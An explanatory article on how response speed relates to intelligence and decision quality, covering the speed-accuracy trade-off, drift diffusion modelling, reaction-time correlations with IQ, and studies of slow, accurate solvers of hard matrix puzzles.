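# Fast decisions and intelligence: how response time relates to decision quality

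## What speed, intelligence and decision quality mean

Response time is the time from receiving a question to giving an answer. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have tried to work out what it reveals about the person and the answer. The same problem comes up at work. Suppose a manager asks four colleagues whether to renew a supplier's contract. Three are still reading the one-page summary when the fourth, Mara, recommends renewing for only one year and gives a reason that sounds right. Her colleagues think she is the most intelligent person in the room, and perhaps she is. But she may have dealt with the same supplier last year, or relied on half the evidence the others wanted, or the question may have been easy for anybody. The manager has to judge how much her speed reveals about her and her advice.

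Everyday English tends to link speed with intelligence. People call a clever person quick-witted, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Does Thinking Fast Mean You're Thinking Smarter?* quotes a Merriam-Webster definition of slowness as "the quality of lacking intelligence or quickness of mind". Francis Galton, the Victorian pioneer of mental measurement, made the same link. From 1884, he timed how fast visitors to his London laboratory responded to the sight of a paper disc or the sound of a hammer. Their reaction times averaged around 185 milliseconds, and he treated them as a proxy for intelligence.

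### The basic terms

Response time includes reading the question and speaking or typing the reply, as well as thinking, so a slow reader and a slow thinker can have the same response time. It excludes any thinking done beforehand, such as when someone reviews a contract the night before a meeting.

Decision quality means how good an answer is, regardless of how quickly it was given. A late answer may cost money, but if speed counted towards quality, quick answers would be better by definition. Where a question has a correct answer, quality is the share of answers a person gets right. Matters of taste are harder to judge because they have no correct answer. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) use the option a person picks most often when the same choice is repeated, because people tend to pick the better option more often. Other researchers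 ask people separately to rank the options and check their choices against the ranking. Neither method suits the supplier's contract, which the firm will decide only once. The sensible standard for that decision is how well it fits what the firm knew and wanted at the time, since a sound choice can still turn out badly.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Researchers call this pattern the positive manifold, and general intelligence, or *g*, is the common factor they extract from it statistically. According to Mashburn et al. (2023), researchers broadly agree on this structure but not on its causes, and the proposed explanations include the speed of elementary mental operations and the control of attention.

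Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. A typical test is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rules behind a grid of figures and picks the one that is missing. If Mara's answer came from remembering last year's trouble with the supplier, she was using a different ability. Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026) call it comprehension-knowledge in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* and define it as the understanding and use of what a person has learned.

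Processing speed is how fast a person completes tasks so simple that almost nobody would make mistakes without a time limit. For example, in a digit-symbol test, people copy out the symbol that a key pairs with each digit, and the score is the number they finish before time runs out. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* gives the classical definition, tasks that anyone can solve given enough time, and adds that scores on them correlate moderately with general intelligence. The meeting did not show Mara's processing speed, because a contract renewal is not a question that everyone would get right given enough time.

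### Three comparisons

The claim that quick answers are good answers can mean at least three things. One is that people who answer quickly do better than people who answer slowly. Another is that a person's quick answers are better than the same person's slow ones. A third is that a person does better when hurried than when unhurried. Studies usually find the opposite of this third claim, a pattern called the speed-accuracy trade-off, in which the same person usually makes more errors on the same kind of problem when hurried to answer sooner.

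An invented example illustrates how much a person's speed, intelligence and decision quality can differ. Mara and her colleagues Tom and Priya each work through ten easy and ten hard problems at their own pace. Later they do a matching set with a limit of 15 seconds a problem.

| | Easy problems, own pace | Hard problems, own pace | Total right, own pace | Total right, 15-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
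| Mara | 10 s on average, 10 of 10 right | 40 s, 8 of 10 right | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Tom | 20 s, 9 of 10 right | 80 s, 5 of 10 right | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Priya | 30 s, 10 of 10 right | 90 s, 9 of 10 right | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Between Mara and Tom, the quicker person did better, but between Mara and Priya, the slower one did. All three were right more often on their quick answers than on their slow ones, because the quick answers came from the easy problems. All three also did worse when hurried, and Priya had the largest drop, with nine fewer right answers. None of these results follows from any of the others.

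Real data comparing people are also mixed. In *Are Faster Participants Always Faster?*, a study of how quickly people name pictures, the faster participants were also more accurate, whether or not the researchers hurried them. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) fits a statistical model to students' answers and response times on a test, and estimates a correlation of -0.41 between ability and speed, so abler students tended to work more slowly. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, since a test problem may need much more checking than a picture name.

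The comparisons can lead to different conclusions even within one experiment. Steinborn and Huestegge (2025), in *On dueling multi-act arithmetic*, had 114 people check sheets of simple sums such as 7 + 4 = 11. Everyone worked alone in the first session. In the second, one group continued alone while the other raced an opponent in the next seat, with a scoreboard in front of them. The duel made people faster and slightly more prone to error, the pattern expected from a speed-accuracy trade-off. But among the duellists, slower people made more mistakes (a correlation of 0.43 on easy sums and 0.25 on hard ones), and among people working alone, speed and errors were almost unrelated. From the first session to the second, about 89% of people changed their error rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points, and only four clearly traded accuracy for speed.

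In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds across a group reverses within its parts. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) treats speed and accuracy as a well-established case. Faster people are generally more accurate, but a person who speeds up tends to become less accurate. Another of the paper's examples is that higher childhood IQ goes with heavier drinking in later life. Few people conclude from this that drinking will raise their IQ. "Bright people are quick, so I should answer quickly" sounds much more reasonable, but it relies on the same inference and doesn't follow without separate evidence about the effects of hurrying.

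Comparing one person's quick and slow answers is easy to confuse with hurrying that person. The first concerns time taken, which is how long a person chose to think before answering, and the second concerns time available, which is how long the situation allowed. If an examiner stops students at random moments, those who had longer will tend to do better, because the extra time let them make more progress. If the students decide for themselves when to stop, a student will stop early where she is already sure and go on where she is not. Her quick answers will therefore tend to be her accurate ones, even though extra thought did her no harm on any question.

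Fudenberg and colleagues formalize this argument with a version of the drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two limits. They call it a trade-off if the chance of a good choice rises with response time, and a complementarity if it falls. Earlier laboratory work they cite found complementarity under normal conditions and a trade-off when experimenters rewarded speed.

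A time limit becomes time pressure when it makes people answer earlier than they otherwise would. Even a limit that isn't tight can do this. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, gave people Raven's matrices under three degrees of time pressure. Even when everyone had ample time to finish, participants sped up from the first problem, and by more than they needed to. Time pressure lowered accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, and the shorter time people spent on each problem did not fully explain that loss.

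The manager has only seen Mara answer at the pace she chose. From her record, he can judge how she compares with her colleagues and whether her quick answers are as good as her slow ones, but not what she would have said with another ten minutes. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018) point out in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* that learning this about anyone requires watching the same person work at several speeds, which ordinary tests do not allow.

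### Whether speed is part of intelligence

Suppose the manager found that Mara reaches the same conclusions as a colleague in half the time. Whether that makes her more intelligent depends partly on facts about minds and partly on how we define intelligence.

Edward Thorndike, an early theorist of mental testing, and his colleagues argued in 1926 that of two people who answer the same questions correctly, the quicker is the more intelligent. Some modern tests follow this idea by giving bonus points for quick solutions. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the best-known map of mental abilities, also supports a link between speed and intelligence. It places *g* at the top and a layer of broad abilities beneath, and Gonthier counts four of these that concern speed: speed on simple tasks, speed of reaction and decision, speed of movement, and fluency in retrieving things from memory. According to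 *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested that speed in elementary processes contributes to *g* itself. A faster thinker might, for example, put the pieces of a problem together before some of them fade from working memory.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) apply the same framework to machines in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. One of these is Speed, which includes reading rate, basic arithmetic and reaction time; solving new problems is a separate ability. The researchers weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but they grant that other weightings could be reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, including 3 of the 10 points for Speed. Dropping Speed and rescaling the other nine abilities would have raised its score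 only to 60%.

The opposing view is that doing the same thinking faster differs from thinking better. John Raven, whose father devised the matrices, compared a timed test to a high-jump contest with a time limit in which everyone must start at the lowest bar, so the best jumpers never get to show how high they can go. Gonthier adds that how fast people answer depends on motivation, personality and caution as well as ability, and that people who care more about the result tend to answer more slowly. Time pressure may also change how test-takers think, leading them to try each of the offered answers to see which looks right instead of working out the missing figure.

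The history of testing also provides some support for this side. The first modern intelligence tests put little weight on speed. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* (Ackerman, 2022) suggests that the group tests of the mid-1910s introduced it more for efficiency than for theoretical reasons. Research over the following decades found that speed and the difficulty of the problems a person can handle behaved like separate abilities.

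The three theorists behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory also disagreed about whether speed is part of a single general intelligence. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, traces the theory's name to 1999, when the test author Richard Woodcock agreed on it with John Horn and John Carroll as a convenient umbrella term. Carroll believed in a general factor, though he allowed that it might be a mathematical artifact. Horn rejected it outright. Raymond Cattell listed speed as one of several general capacities, alongside fluid reasoning. All three models include speed among human abilities, but only Carroll's has a single general intelligence that speed could be part of.

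Tijmstra and Bolsinova argue that a test always measures ability at some speed, and that people's ranking can change when the speed changes. In the invented example, Priya does better than Mara when they set their own pace, but Mara does better when the limit is 15 seconds. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty of the task on which that person would have an even chance of success given unlimited time. By that definition, Priya has more ability. Thorndike's rule does not rank them, because it applies only to people who get the same questions right.

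## Telling skill apart from haste in a record of answers

Thorndike's rule ranks two people only when they get the same questions right, which seldom happens. Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, give the invented example of Mick, aged 73, and Justin, aged 22, who decide as quickly as they can whether strings of letters are real words. Justin answers much faster, but Mick is right slightly more often. Justin might be better at the task, Mick might be more careful, or Mick might just be slower to press the button. Average speed and accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers therefore use a model of how an answer forms over time to estimate the skill and caution that would produce each person's record.

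### The drift diffusion model

The best-known model of this kind is the drift diffusion model, which Fudenberg and colleagues adapted for their argument about when people stop thinking. Ohio State University's *Annotated diffusion model papers list* traces it to the psychologist Roger Ratcliff's 1978 paper *A theory of memory retrieval*. In the model, a person choosing between two answers keeps a running balance of the evidence for each and answers when the balance reaches either limit.

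Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, illustrate the difference between skill and haste with a random walk. A counter starts at 10 and moves until it reaches 20, the right answer, or 0, the wrong one. Each step has a 55% chance of moving it up by one and otherwise moves it down by one. The counter reaches the right answer on 88% of attempts and takes 76 steps on average. If better evidence raises the chance of an upward step to 60%, it is right 98% of the time and takes only 48 steps. If the chance stays at 55% but the limits narrow to 0 and 12, with the start at 6, it takes only 32 steps but is right 77% of the time. Both changes make answers quicker, but better evidence makes them more accurate while narrower limits make them less accurate.

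The full model replaces the steps with continuous movement. The drift rate, *v*, is how fast the balance moves towards the right answer on average, and measures skill on the task. The threshold, *a*, is the distance between the two limits, and measures caution. The balance starts midway between them unless the person already leans towards one answer. Because the movement is noisy, the same person takes different times over similar questions and sometimes ends at the wrong limit. The response time is the decision time plus a non-decision time, which covers taking in the question and making the response.

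With the noise set to 1 and time in seconds, the model gives two formulas:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−*va*))

mean decision time = (*a* / 2*v*) × tanh(*va* / 2)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Accuracy depends only on *v* times *a*, so doubling a person's caution improves it as much as doubling their skill. Someone with *v* = 1 and *a* = 2 and someone with *v* = 2 and *a* = 1 are both right 88% of the time, but the first takes four times as long (0.76 seconds against 0.19). We can therefore separate skill from caution by using accuracy and time together, but not by using accuracy alone.

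Four invented people show how misleading speed is on its own:

| | Drift rate *v* (skill) | Threshold *a* (caution) | Right answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Owen | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| Leila | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| Sam | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.24 s |

Owen and Sam are almost equally fast, but Owen has twice Sam's skill. Leila is the most skilled of the four, but she takes twice as long as Sam, so ranking them by speed would put her third. Nadia is as skilled as Owen but is the slowest because she demands twice as much evidence before she answers.

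### Working backwards from a record

In practice we know the accuracy and the times, so we have to solve the formulas for skill and caution. *P* is the share of right answers and *T* is the mean decision time.

1. Take the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, *L* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)). This equals *v* times *a*.
2. The drift rate is *v* = √(*L* × (2*P* − 1) / 2*T*).
3. The threshold is *a* = *L* / *v*.

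Leila's 98.2% gives *L* = 4. With her 0.48 seconds, the second step gives *v* = 2, and so *a* = 2.

We can try this on data from an experiment by Dutilh and colleagues. Twenty psychology students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. In the easy version 20% of the dots moved together, and in the hard version 10%. In some blocks the students got a warning if they took longer than 0.8 seconds and no feedback on errors. In others they got feedback on errors but could take up to three seconds. The last two columns below are rough estimates from the group averages, assuming a non-decision time of 0.3 seconds.

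| | Right answers | Mean response time | Drift rate *v* | Threshold *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, speed stressed | 75% | 0.52 s | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Hard, accuracy stressed | 86% | 0.75 s | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Easy, speed stressed | 85% | 0.49 s | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Easy, accuracy stressed | 95% | 0.63 s | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The threshold changes with the instructions and hardly at all with difficulty. The drift rate changes mostly with difficulty. It also seems to rise a little when the instructions stress accuracy, but this rise almost disappears if the assumed non-decision time is 0.35 seconds instead of 0.3.

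Non-decision time matters, but nobody observes it directly, so researchers infer it from the spread of the response times. A constant delay makes every answer later by the same amount and doesn't change the spread, while drift rate and threshold both do. *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, an online calculator, takes the mean response time, the variance and the share of right answers, and returns drift rate, threshold and non-decision time. Users who timed answers in milliseconds must divide the variance by a million, not a thousand, to convert it to seconds squared. They should also check the noise setting before comparing results, because many researchers set it to 0.1, which makes every drift rate and threshold ten times smaller than a setting of 1 does.

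More elaborate methods use the whole distribution of times. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, lower skill delays a person's slowest answers (the 90th percentile) about four times as much as their quickest (the 10th), while a change in caution shifts the slowest about twice as much as the quickest. In the simple version of the model, which starts midway between the two answers, right and wrong answers take equally long. If a person's errors are much slower or faster than their right answers, the simple formulas leave something out, such as a drift rate or starting point that varies from question to question.

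To test how reliable such inferences are, Dutilh and colleagues built 14 pairs of conditions from the dots experiment and sent them to 17 teams of specialists. The teams had to work out whether the two conditions in each pair differed in difficulty, caution or bias towards one answer, without knowing what the experimenters had changed. Their methods varied widely, and two teams fitted no model at all. The teams reached broadly similar conclusions, although the choice of method made some difference, and many simple approaches did as well as complicated ones.

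The model doesn't separate skill from haste perfectly, however. In some experiments, instructions to be more careful raised the threshold, as expected, but also changed the estimated drift rate or non-decision time. The model could be at fault, or people who are trying to be careful may really look more closely at the screen.

Even a clean estimate of drift rate measures skill only on a particular kind of question. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* (Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues, 2017) compares drift rate to the pointer on a pair of scales, with the person's ability on one side and the question's difficulty on the other. Two people's drift rates are therefore comparable only if they faced the same questions. Practice can also raise drift rate. Linking drift rate to general intelligence requires separate evidence, although several studies have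 found a correlation.

### Ability and speed as separate traits

Test designers usually work with questions that take much longer than a glance at some dots, and they often use a different model, which the psychometrician Wim van der Linden published in 2007. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* describes it alongside the drift diffusion model. It treats ability and speed as two traits of a person and gives each its own formula:

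chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(ability − difficulty)))

typical time = exp(time demand − speed)

The number *k* measures how sharply a question separates more able people from less able ones. Each question has its own difficulty and its own time demand, so an easy question can still take a long time. If a question typically takes 60 seconds, someone with a speed of 0.3 will typically take 44 seconds and someone with a speed of −0.3 will take 81, whatever their ability. Individual times vary around these values. Researchers call the model hierarchical because a further layer describes how ability and speed vary together across people. They estimate the correlation between the two from the data, and it can be positive, negative or zero.

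The hierarchical model has no threshold, so a person's caution affects their estimated ability and speed instead. Someone with a drift rate of 1.5 and a threshold of 1 gets 82% right in 0.21 seconds. Nadia is less skilled but has twice the threshold, and she gets 88% right. The model therefore gives her a higher ability estimate and a lower speed estimate. Like Mara's record, these estimates describe how people do at the pace they choose, not how they would do if hurried.

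On long questions the hierarchical model still predicts far better than the plain drift diffusion model. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* compares the models on 500 Canadian students who answered 12 mathematics questions, with median times from 38 to 185 seconds. The researchers withheld some of each student's answers and times and predicted them from the rest. On a typical question, the withheld results were about 360 times more probable under the hierarchical model than under the plain diffusion model. A modified diffusion model that allowed for each student's general pace came a close second.

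The plain model did badly partly because it had no such allowance. Its threshold also affects both response time and accuracy. If a person with no drift toward either answer takes a minute on average, the threshold must be about 15, and at that threshold even someone with a drift rate of 0.2 is right 96% of the time. The model therefore fits poorly when questions take minutes and fairly able students still often get them wrong.

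### Where the method breaks down

The most common problem is a short record. If someone answers 20 quick questions with a mean decision time of 0.76 seconds, the estimated drift rate is 1.08 with 18 right and 0.89 with 17 right, so one more mistake lowers the person's apparent skill by about a sixth. Longer records help, but Frischkorn and Schubert (2018), in *Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research*, report that drift rates from a single task are only moderately reliable, at between 0.38 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect. They recommend measuring people on several tasks. In the study they draw on, 44% of the variation in drift rates was consistent across three tasks and two occasions. For threshold and non-decision time the figure was between 32% and 36%, so a person who is cautious on one task may not be on the next.

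Hasty answers also give less information about ability than careful ones. In simulations in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, 10 questions answered with a high evidence threshold gave better estimates of ability than 20 answered with about half that threshold. When answers rest on little evidence, able people miss more questions and less able people get more right by luck, so their scores move closer together. Using response times as well as answers recovers some of this information. In another of the simulations, it cut the typical error in estimated ability by 12.5%.

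If a person makes no errors, the odds of a right answer are infinite and the first step of the calculation fails. A common fix is to count half an error. For someone with a mean decision time of 0.76 seconds, this gives a drift rate of 1.5 after 20 perfect answers and 2.0 after 200, so the estimate depends on the number of questions asked. It is better to choose questions hard enough to produce some mistakes. Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues instead fitted all 916 of their participants together, so that the pattern in the whole group helped to constrain the estimates for people who had made few errors.

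The model does not apply to questions that take minutes. Ratcliff and McKoon limit it to single-stage decisions with a mean response time under about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they explicitly exclude reasoning tasks. The formulas still produce estimates for longer tasks, but there is little reason to believe them. On the hard problems in the earlier example, Mara got 8 of 10 right in 40 seconds each and Priya got 9 of 10 right in 90 seconds each. The three steps yield almost identical drift rates (0.102 and 0.099) and a much higher level of caution for Priya. But both of them read, tried approaches, abandoned some and checked the result, and no single balance of evidence moved steadily throughout that process. Ten problems each would be too few even if the model applied.

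The calculation also assumes that a person's caution stays constant. *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* points out that fitting the standard model treats the choices as independent and discards their order. Suppose Nadia gets bored halfway through and drops her threshold from 2 to 1. Fitting all her answers together gives a threshold of 1.5, which she never used, and a drift rate of 0.94, although her true drift rate was 1 throughout. Analysing the two halves separately would reveal the change, but each estimate would rest on half as many answers.

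For decades, psychologists have used subtraction in place of a model to separate skill from caution. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower and make more errors when the word spells a different colour. Researchers subtract performance on the easy version from performance on the hard one, hoping that a person's general caution will cancel out. The formulas show that it doesn't. If two people have the same skill, both have a drift rate of 2 on easy items and 1 on hard ones. If the more careful person has a threshold of 2, that person takes 0.28 seconds longer on hard items and makes 10 percentage points more errors. If the other has a threshold of 1, the differences are 0.04 seconds and 15 points. The careful person therefore looks far worse at handling the conflict when judged by time, but better when judged by errors.

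Differences in caution therefore push time costs and error costs in opposite directions, while differences in skill push them the same way. In *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, Hedge, Powell and colleagues found that the correlation between the two costs averaged only 0.17 across 114 effects from 43 studies, and ranged from −0.45 to 0.78. The correlations are low partly because difference scores are noisy. But even after a correction for typical levels of noise, most would stay below 0.5, which is low for two measures that are supposed to capture the same thing.

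If differences in caution weaken the agreement, it should improve when people have less freedom to choose how cautious to be. Hedge and colleagues found that the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.36 when instructions stressed speed. They then gave 102 people the Simon task, in which an item's position on the screen can suggest the wrong button. In one version, easy and hard items were mixed at random so that nobody could adjust their caution in advance. Time and error costs correlated at 0.61 in this version, compared with −0.20 when easy and hard items came in separate blocks. People's time costs in the mixed and blocked versions correlated at only 0.10.

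## Judging whether quick people are more intelligent

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to respond faster on simple tasks. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, pooled 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that higher scorers were quicker on average. On some measures, the link was stronger for more complex tasks. According to Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, the correlations in that review ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time, where people press one button as soon as a signal appears, to −0.40 when people chose among eight responses. A negative correlation means that higher scorers tended to take less time. *The Construct Validity of Intellect and Openness as Distinct Aspects of Personality* gives a mean correlation of −0.24 across speed measures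 in one literature review.

To get a feel for correlations of this size, pick two people at random and bet that the quicker one is also the more intelligent. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

where *r* is the size of the correlation and the angle is in radians. With a correlation of 0.22 the bet wins 57% of the time, and with 0.40 it wins 63%. A coin toss would win 50%. Mara's manager would therefore do slightly better than chance by betting on the quickest person in the room, if renewing a contract were like pressing buttons.

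Der and Deary tested 2,196 people from the Glasgow area in three groups, aged about 30, 50 and 69. In the simple reaction task, people pressed a button whenever a zero appeared. In the four-choice task, they matched one of four digits to one of four buttons. The correlation between simple reaction time and a general intelligence test was −0.27 at 30, −0.30 at 50 and −0.32 at 69. For four-choice time it was −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53. Simple reaction time is less stable (its correlation from one session to another is 0.67, against 0.92 for four-choice time), which weakens its correlation with other measures. But correcting for this instability in the 50-year-olds gives about −0.37 for simple reaction time, still well short of the corrected −0.49 for four-choice time. Choosing evidently draws on something that the intelligence test also measures.

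The link with simple reaction time was also lopsided. High scorers nearly all reacted quickly, while low scorers ranged from quick to very slow. A very slow reaction is therefore some evidence of a low score, but a very quick one is weak evidence either way.

Mixing ages makes such correlations look stronger, because older people on average react more slowly and score lower. When Der and Deary combined their three age groups, the correlation for four-choice reaction time was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. With age held constant, it was −0.49. Time limits on the intelligence test may also add to the correlation, because both tests then depend on speed. Der and Deary's test allowed 10 minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each, so slow readers lost marks. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* points out that many studies in this field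 use time-limited reasoning tests.

### Why quick people score higher

Jensen took the link between speed and intelligence as a clue that intelligence might depend on how fast nerve cells conduct signals. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* lists the basic operations whose speed might matter: taking in what is on the page, reaching the contents of short-term memory, and retrieving things from long-term memory. Anyone who does these a little faster gains a little on every test that uses them, which could give rise to *g*. *Binet's Error* compares people, under this theory, to computers that run the same program on faster or slower processors. Raw reaction times give the theory only limited support, and *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* describes choice reaction time as a rather modest predictor of test scores.

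Raw times mix skill with caution and with the speed of pressing a button, so drift rate should be a fairer test of the theory. Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020) review the studies that used it in *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence*. In 2007 Florian Schmiedek and colleagues found that drift rate was related to intelligence and that the model's other parameters were not. In 2010 Ratcliff and two colleagues found correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 between IQ and drift rate in two tasks, one that asked whether strings of letters were words and one that tested recognition memory. Both are higher than the correlations with raw times in Sheppard and Vernon's review. According to Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences*, there is no consistent evidence that more intelligent people set higher or lower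 thresholds. So in quick decisions, intelligent people seem to be fast because they accumulate evidence faster, not because they settle for less of it.

Drift rate also explains the worst performance rule, the finding that a person's slowest answers on a task correlate with intelligence more strongly than their fastest ones. A low drift rate delays slow answers much more than quick ones, so differences in skill show up mainly in the slow answers. Nobody has established that the rule carries over from laboratory tasks to meetings, but if it does, Mara's quickest answer of the day is the least useful for judging her intelligence.

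Most of this work used tasks that take about a second. Jensen reported that the link between raw times and intelligence strengthens as typical times rise from about 300 milliseconds to between 500 and 900, then weakens once they pass 1,200. He suspected that people use different strategies on the longer tasks. Lerche and colleagues gave 125 people 18 tasks with numbers, figures and words, some of which took about 600 milliseconds and others about three seconds. Drift rates across the tasks shared a factor that was strongly related to general intelligence, and the slower tasks accounted for differences in intelligence that the faster ones did not. This suggests that raw times become less useful on longer tasks because they also reflect caution and strategy, while skill still matters. A sample of 125 is small for a statistical model of 18 tasks, but *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive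 ability measures* describes a similar result with five tasks. Drift rates formed one factor that correlated with every other ability factor in the study, both times people took the tests.

Researchers often call drift rate "speed of information processing", which makes the evidence seem to support Jensen. Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) argue in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* that this label is wrong. They used a model in which evidence for each possible answer builds up separately until one total reaches a threshold. Suppose one person's evidence builds up at a rate of 3 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, and another's at 5 and 4. The second person has a higher average rate, 4.5 against 2, but will make more mistakes because the gap between the two rates is only 1, compared with 2 for the first person. Weigard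 and colleagues call the average rate speed and the gap efficiency. They fitted both this model and the diffusion model to simple decisions by 1,072 young adults, 9,284 children aged 9 and 10, and 226 people recruited online, and concluded that drift rate mainly measures the gap. *Composite reaction time and variability correlate with whole-brain white-matter characteristics* supports this conclusion, because drift rate in that study was more closely related to accuracy and the variability of response times than to average time.

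The drift-rate studies therefore don't clearly favor the mental-speed theory over its main rival, executive attention, which is the ability to stay focused and avoid distraction. Mashburn et al. describe growing tension between the two explanations, but a person who is good at separating relevant from irrelevant evidence would have a high drift rate under either one. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* argues that tests of mental control share only what drift rate measures. If Weigard and colleagues are right about what drift rate measures, this finding supports the attention theory at least as much as the speed theory.

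Another objection is that if intelligence rested on processing speed, making people faster should make them better at other things. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, cite a 2013 book by the psychologist Paul Verhaeghen for the finding that gains in processing speed do not transfer to tests people have not practised. A defender of Jensen could reply that practice teaches people the tricks of one task without changing their underlying speed, in which case the training did not test the theory. The finding is a stronger argument against speed drills than against the theory.

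It is also unclear whether people have a single mental speed. A small study, *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*, measured how long people needed to see a shape to recognise it. Those who needed less time scored higher on a matrix test (a correlation of −0.34). People who mentally rotated figures faster also scored higher, but the two speeds had no significant correlation with each other. If both depended on a single mental speed, they should have been correlated, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a modest link. Sheppard and Vernon found that shared genetic influences account for a substantial part of the correlation between speed and IQ. This is compatible with either speed producing intelligence or some other property of the brain producing both.

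### Slow answers to hard puzzles

Schirner and colleagues studied problems that take much longer than a second to solve. Their 1,176 participants came from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study of healthy adults aged 22 to 35. Everyone took a 24-item matrix test, similar to Raven's, with no time limit. The puzzles got steadily harder, and the test stopped after five wrong answers in a row. Participants also took two tests of processing speed, on which higher scores mean faster performance. The table shows the correlations.

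| | General intelligence | Matrix score | Median time on correct matrix answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix score | 0.79 | | 0.72 |
| Median time on correct matrix answers | 0.50 | 0.72 | |
| Card-sorting speed test | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Pattern speed test | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

As usual, more intelligent people were faster on the speed tests. On the matrix test, however, people with higher scores took longer over their correct answers. Speed on simple tasks barely predicted how long people took over a puzzle, as the near-zero figures in the last column show, and this matters just as much for anyone judging colleagues.

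The figure of 0.72 overstates the case, though, because each person's median time covers only the puzzles they solved. Suppose two people both take 10 seconds on easy puzzles and 60 on hard ones. One solves only eight easy puzzles, so their median is 10 seconds. The other solves the same eight and 12 hard ones, so their median is 60 seconds. The better solver looks six times slower, even though both work at the same pace.

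To avoid this problem, Schirner and colleagues compared people's response times on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers gave correct answers faster than lower scorers on the first eight puzzles but more slowly on the other sixteen. This pattern held whether the researchers ranked people by matrix score or by general intelligence.

To explain the pattern, the researchers built computer models of the brains of 650 of the participants. Each model linked 379 simulated regions according to that person's own map of nerve fibres. They adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between regions until the simulated activity matched the person's brain scans. They then connected every model to the same small decision circuit, in which two groups of neurons compete and the first to reach a set firing rate determines the answer. When its input was weaker and more synchronised, the circuit usually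 gathered evidence for longer and made fewer errors. Models of people with higher matrix scores were slower and more accurate, as the people themselves were.

The simulations offer a possible mechanism for trading speed against accuracy, but the link to real people is weak. Across individuals, the average synchrony between brain regions correlated at only 0.13 with solving time and 0.02 with general intelligence. The much higher correlations of matrix score with the model's accuracy (0.77) and decision time (0.69) come from averages over groups of people and from one example pairing of brain regions. Of the 90 pairings the researchers tried, matrix score correlated significantly with decision time in 57 and with accuracy in only 19. They acknowledge that their mechanism may be one of countless that would fit the data.

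The explanation is also incomplete. People with more synchronised brains were slower on every puzzle, whereas high scorers were slower only on the hard ones. Synchrony could explain why some people are slow and careful in general, but it can't by itself explain why high scorers solve the first eight puzzles quickly and then slow down. Schirner and colleagues suggest that the ability to switch between fast and slow modes matters, but they fitted each model to scans of a resting brain, so the simulations do not show anyone switching.

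### Whether clever people think slowly

High scorers were faster on the simple tests and the easy puzzles, so the headline that clever people think slowly is too broad. They did take longer over the hard puzzles they got right, but even this has explanations unrelated to thinking speed.

A quick correct answer can be a lucky guess. Suppose a puzzle has five possible answers. Solving it always takes 60 seconds, while giving up and guessing takes 10 seconds and is right one time in five.

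| | 100 strong solvers | 100 weak solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out in 60 s | 60 | 10 |
| Guess in 10 s | 40 | 90 |
| Guess correctly | 8 | 18 |
| Average time on correct answers | 54 s | 28 s |

The strong solvers seem to take almost twice as long, although everyone who solved the puzzle rather than guessed took exactly a minute. Looking only at correct answers doesn't remove the problem, because most of the weak group's correct answers are guesses. On easy puzzles hardly anyone needs to guess, so the distortion disappears, which would produce a switch much like the one Schirner and colleagues found. Excluding implausibly fast answers would be a simple check.

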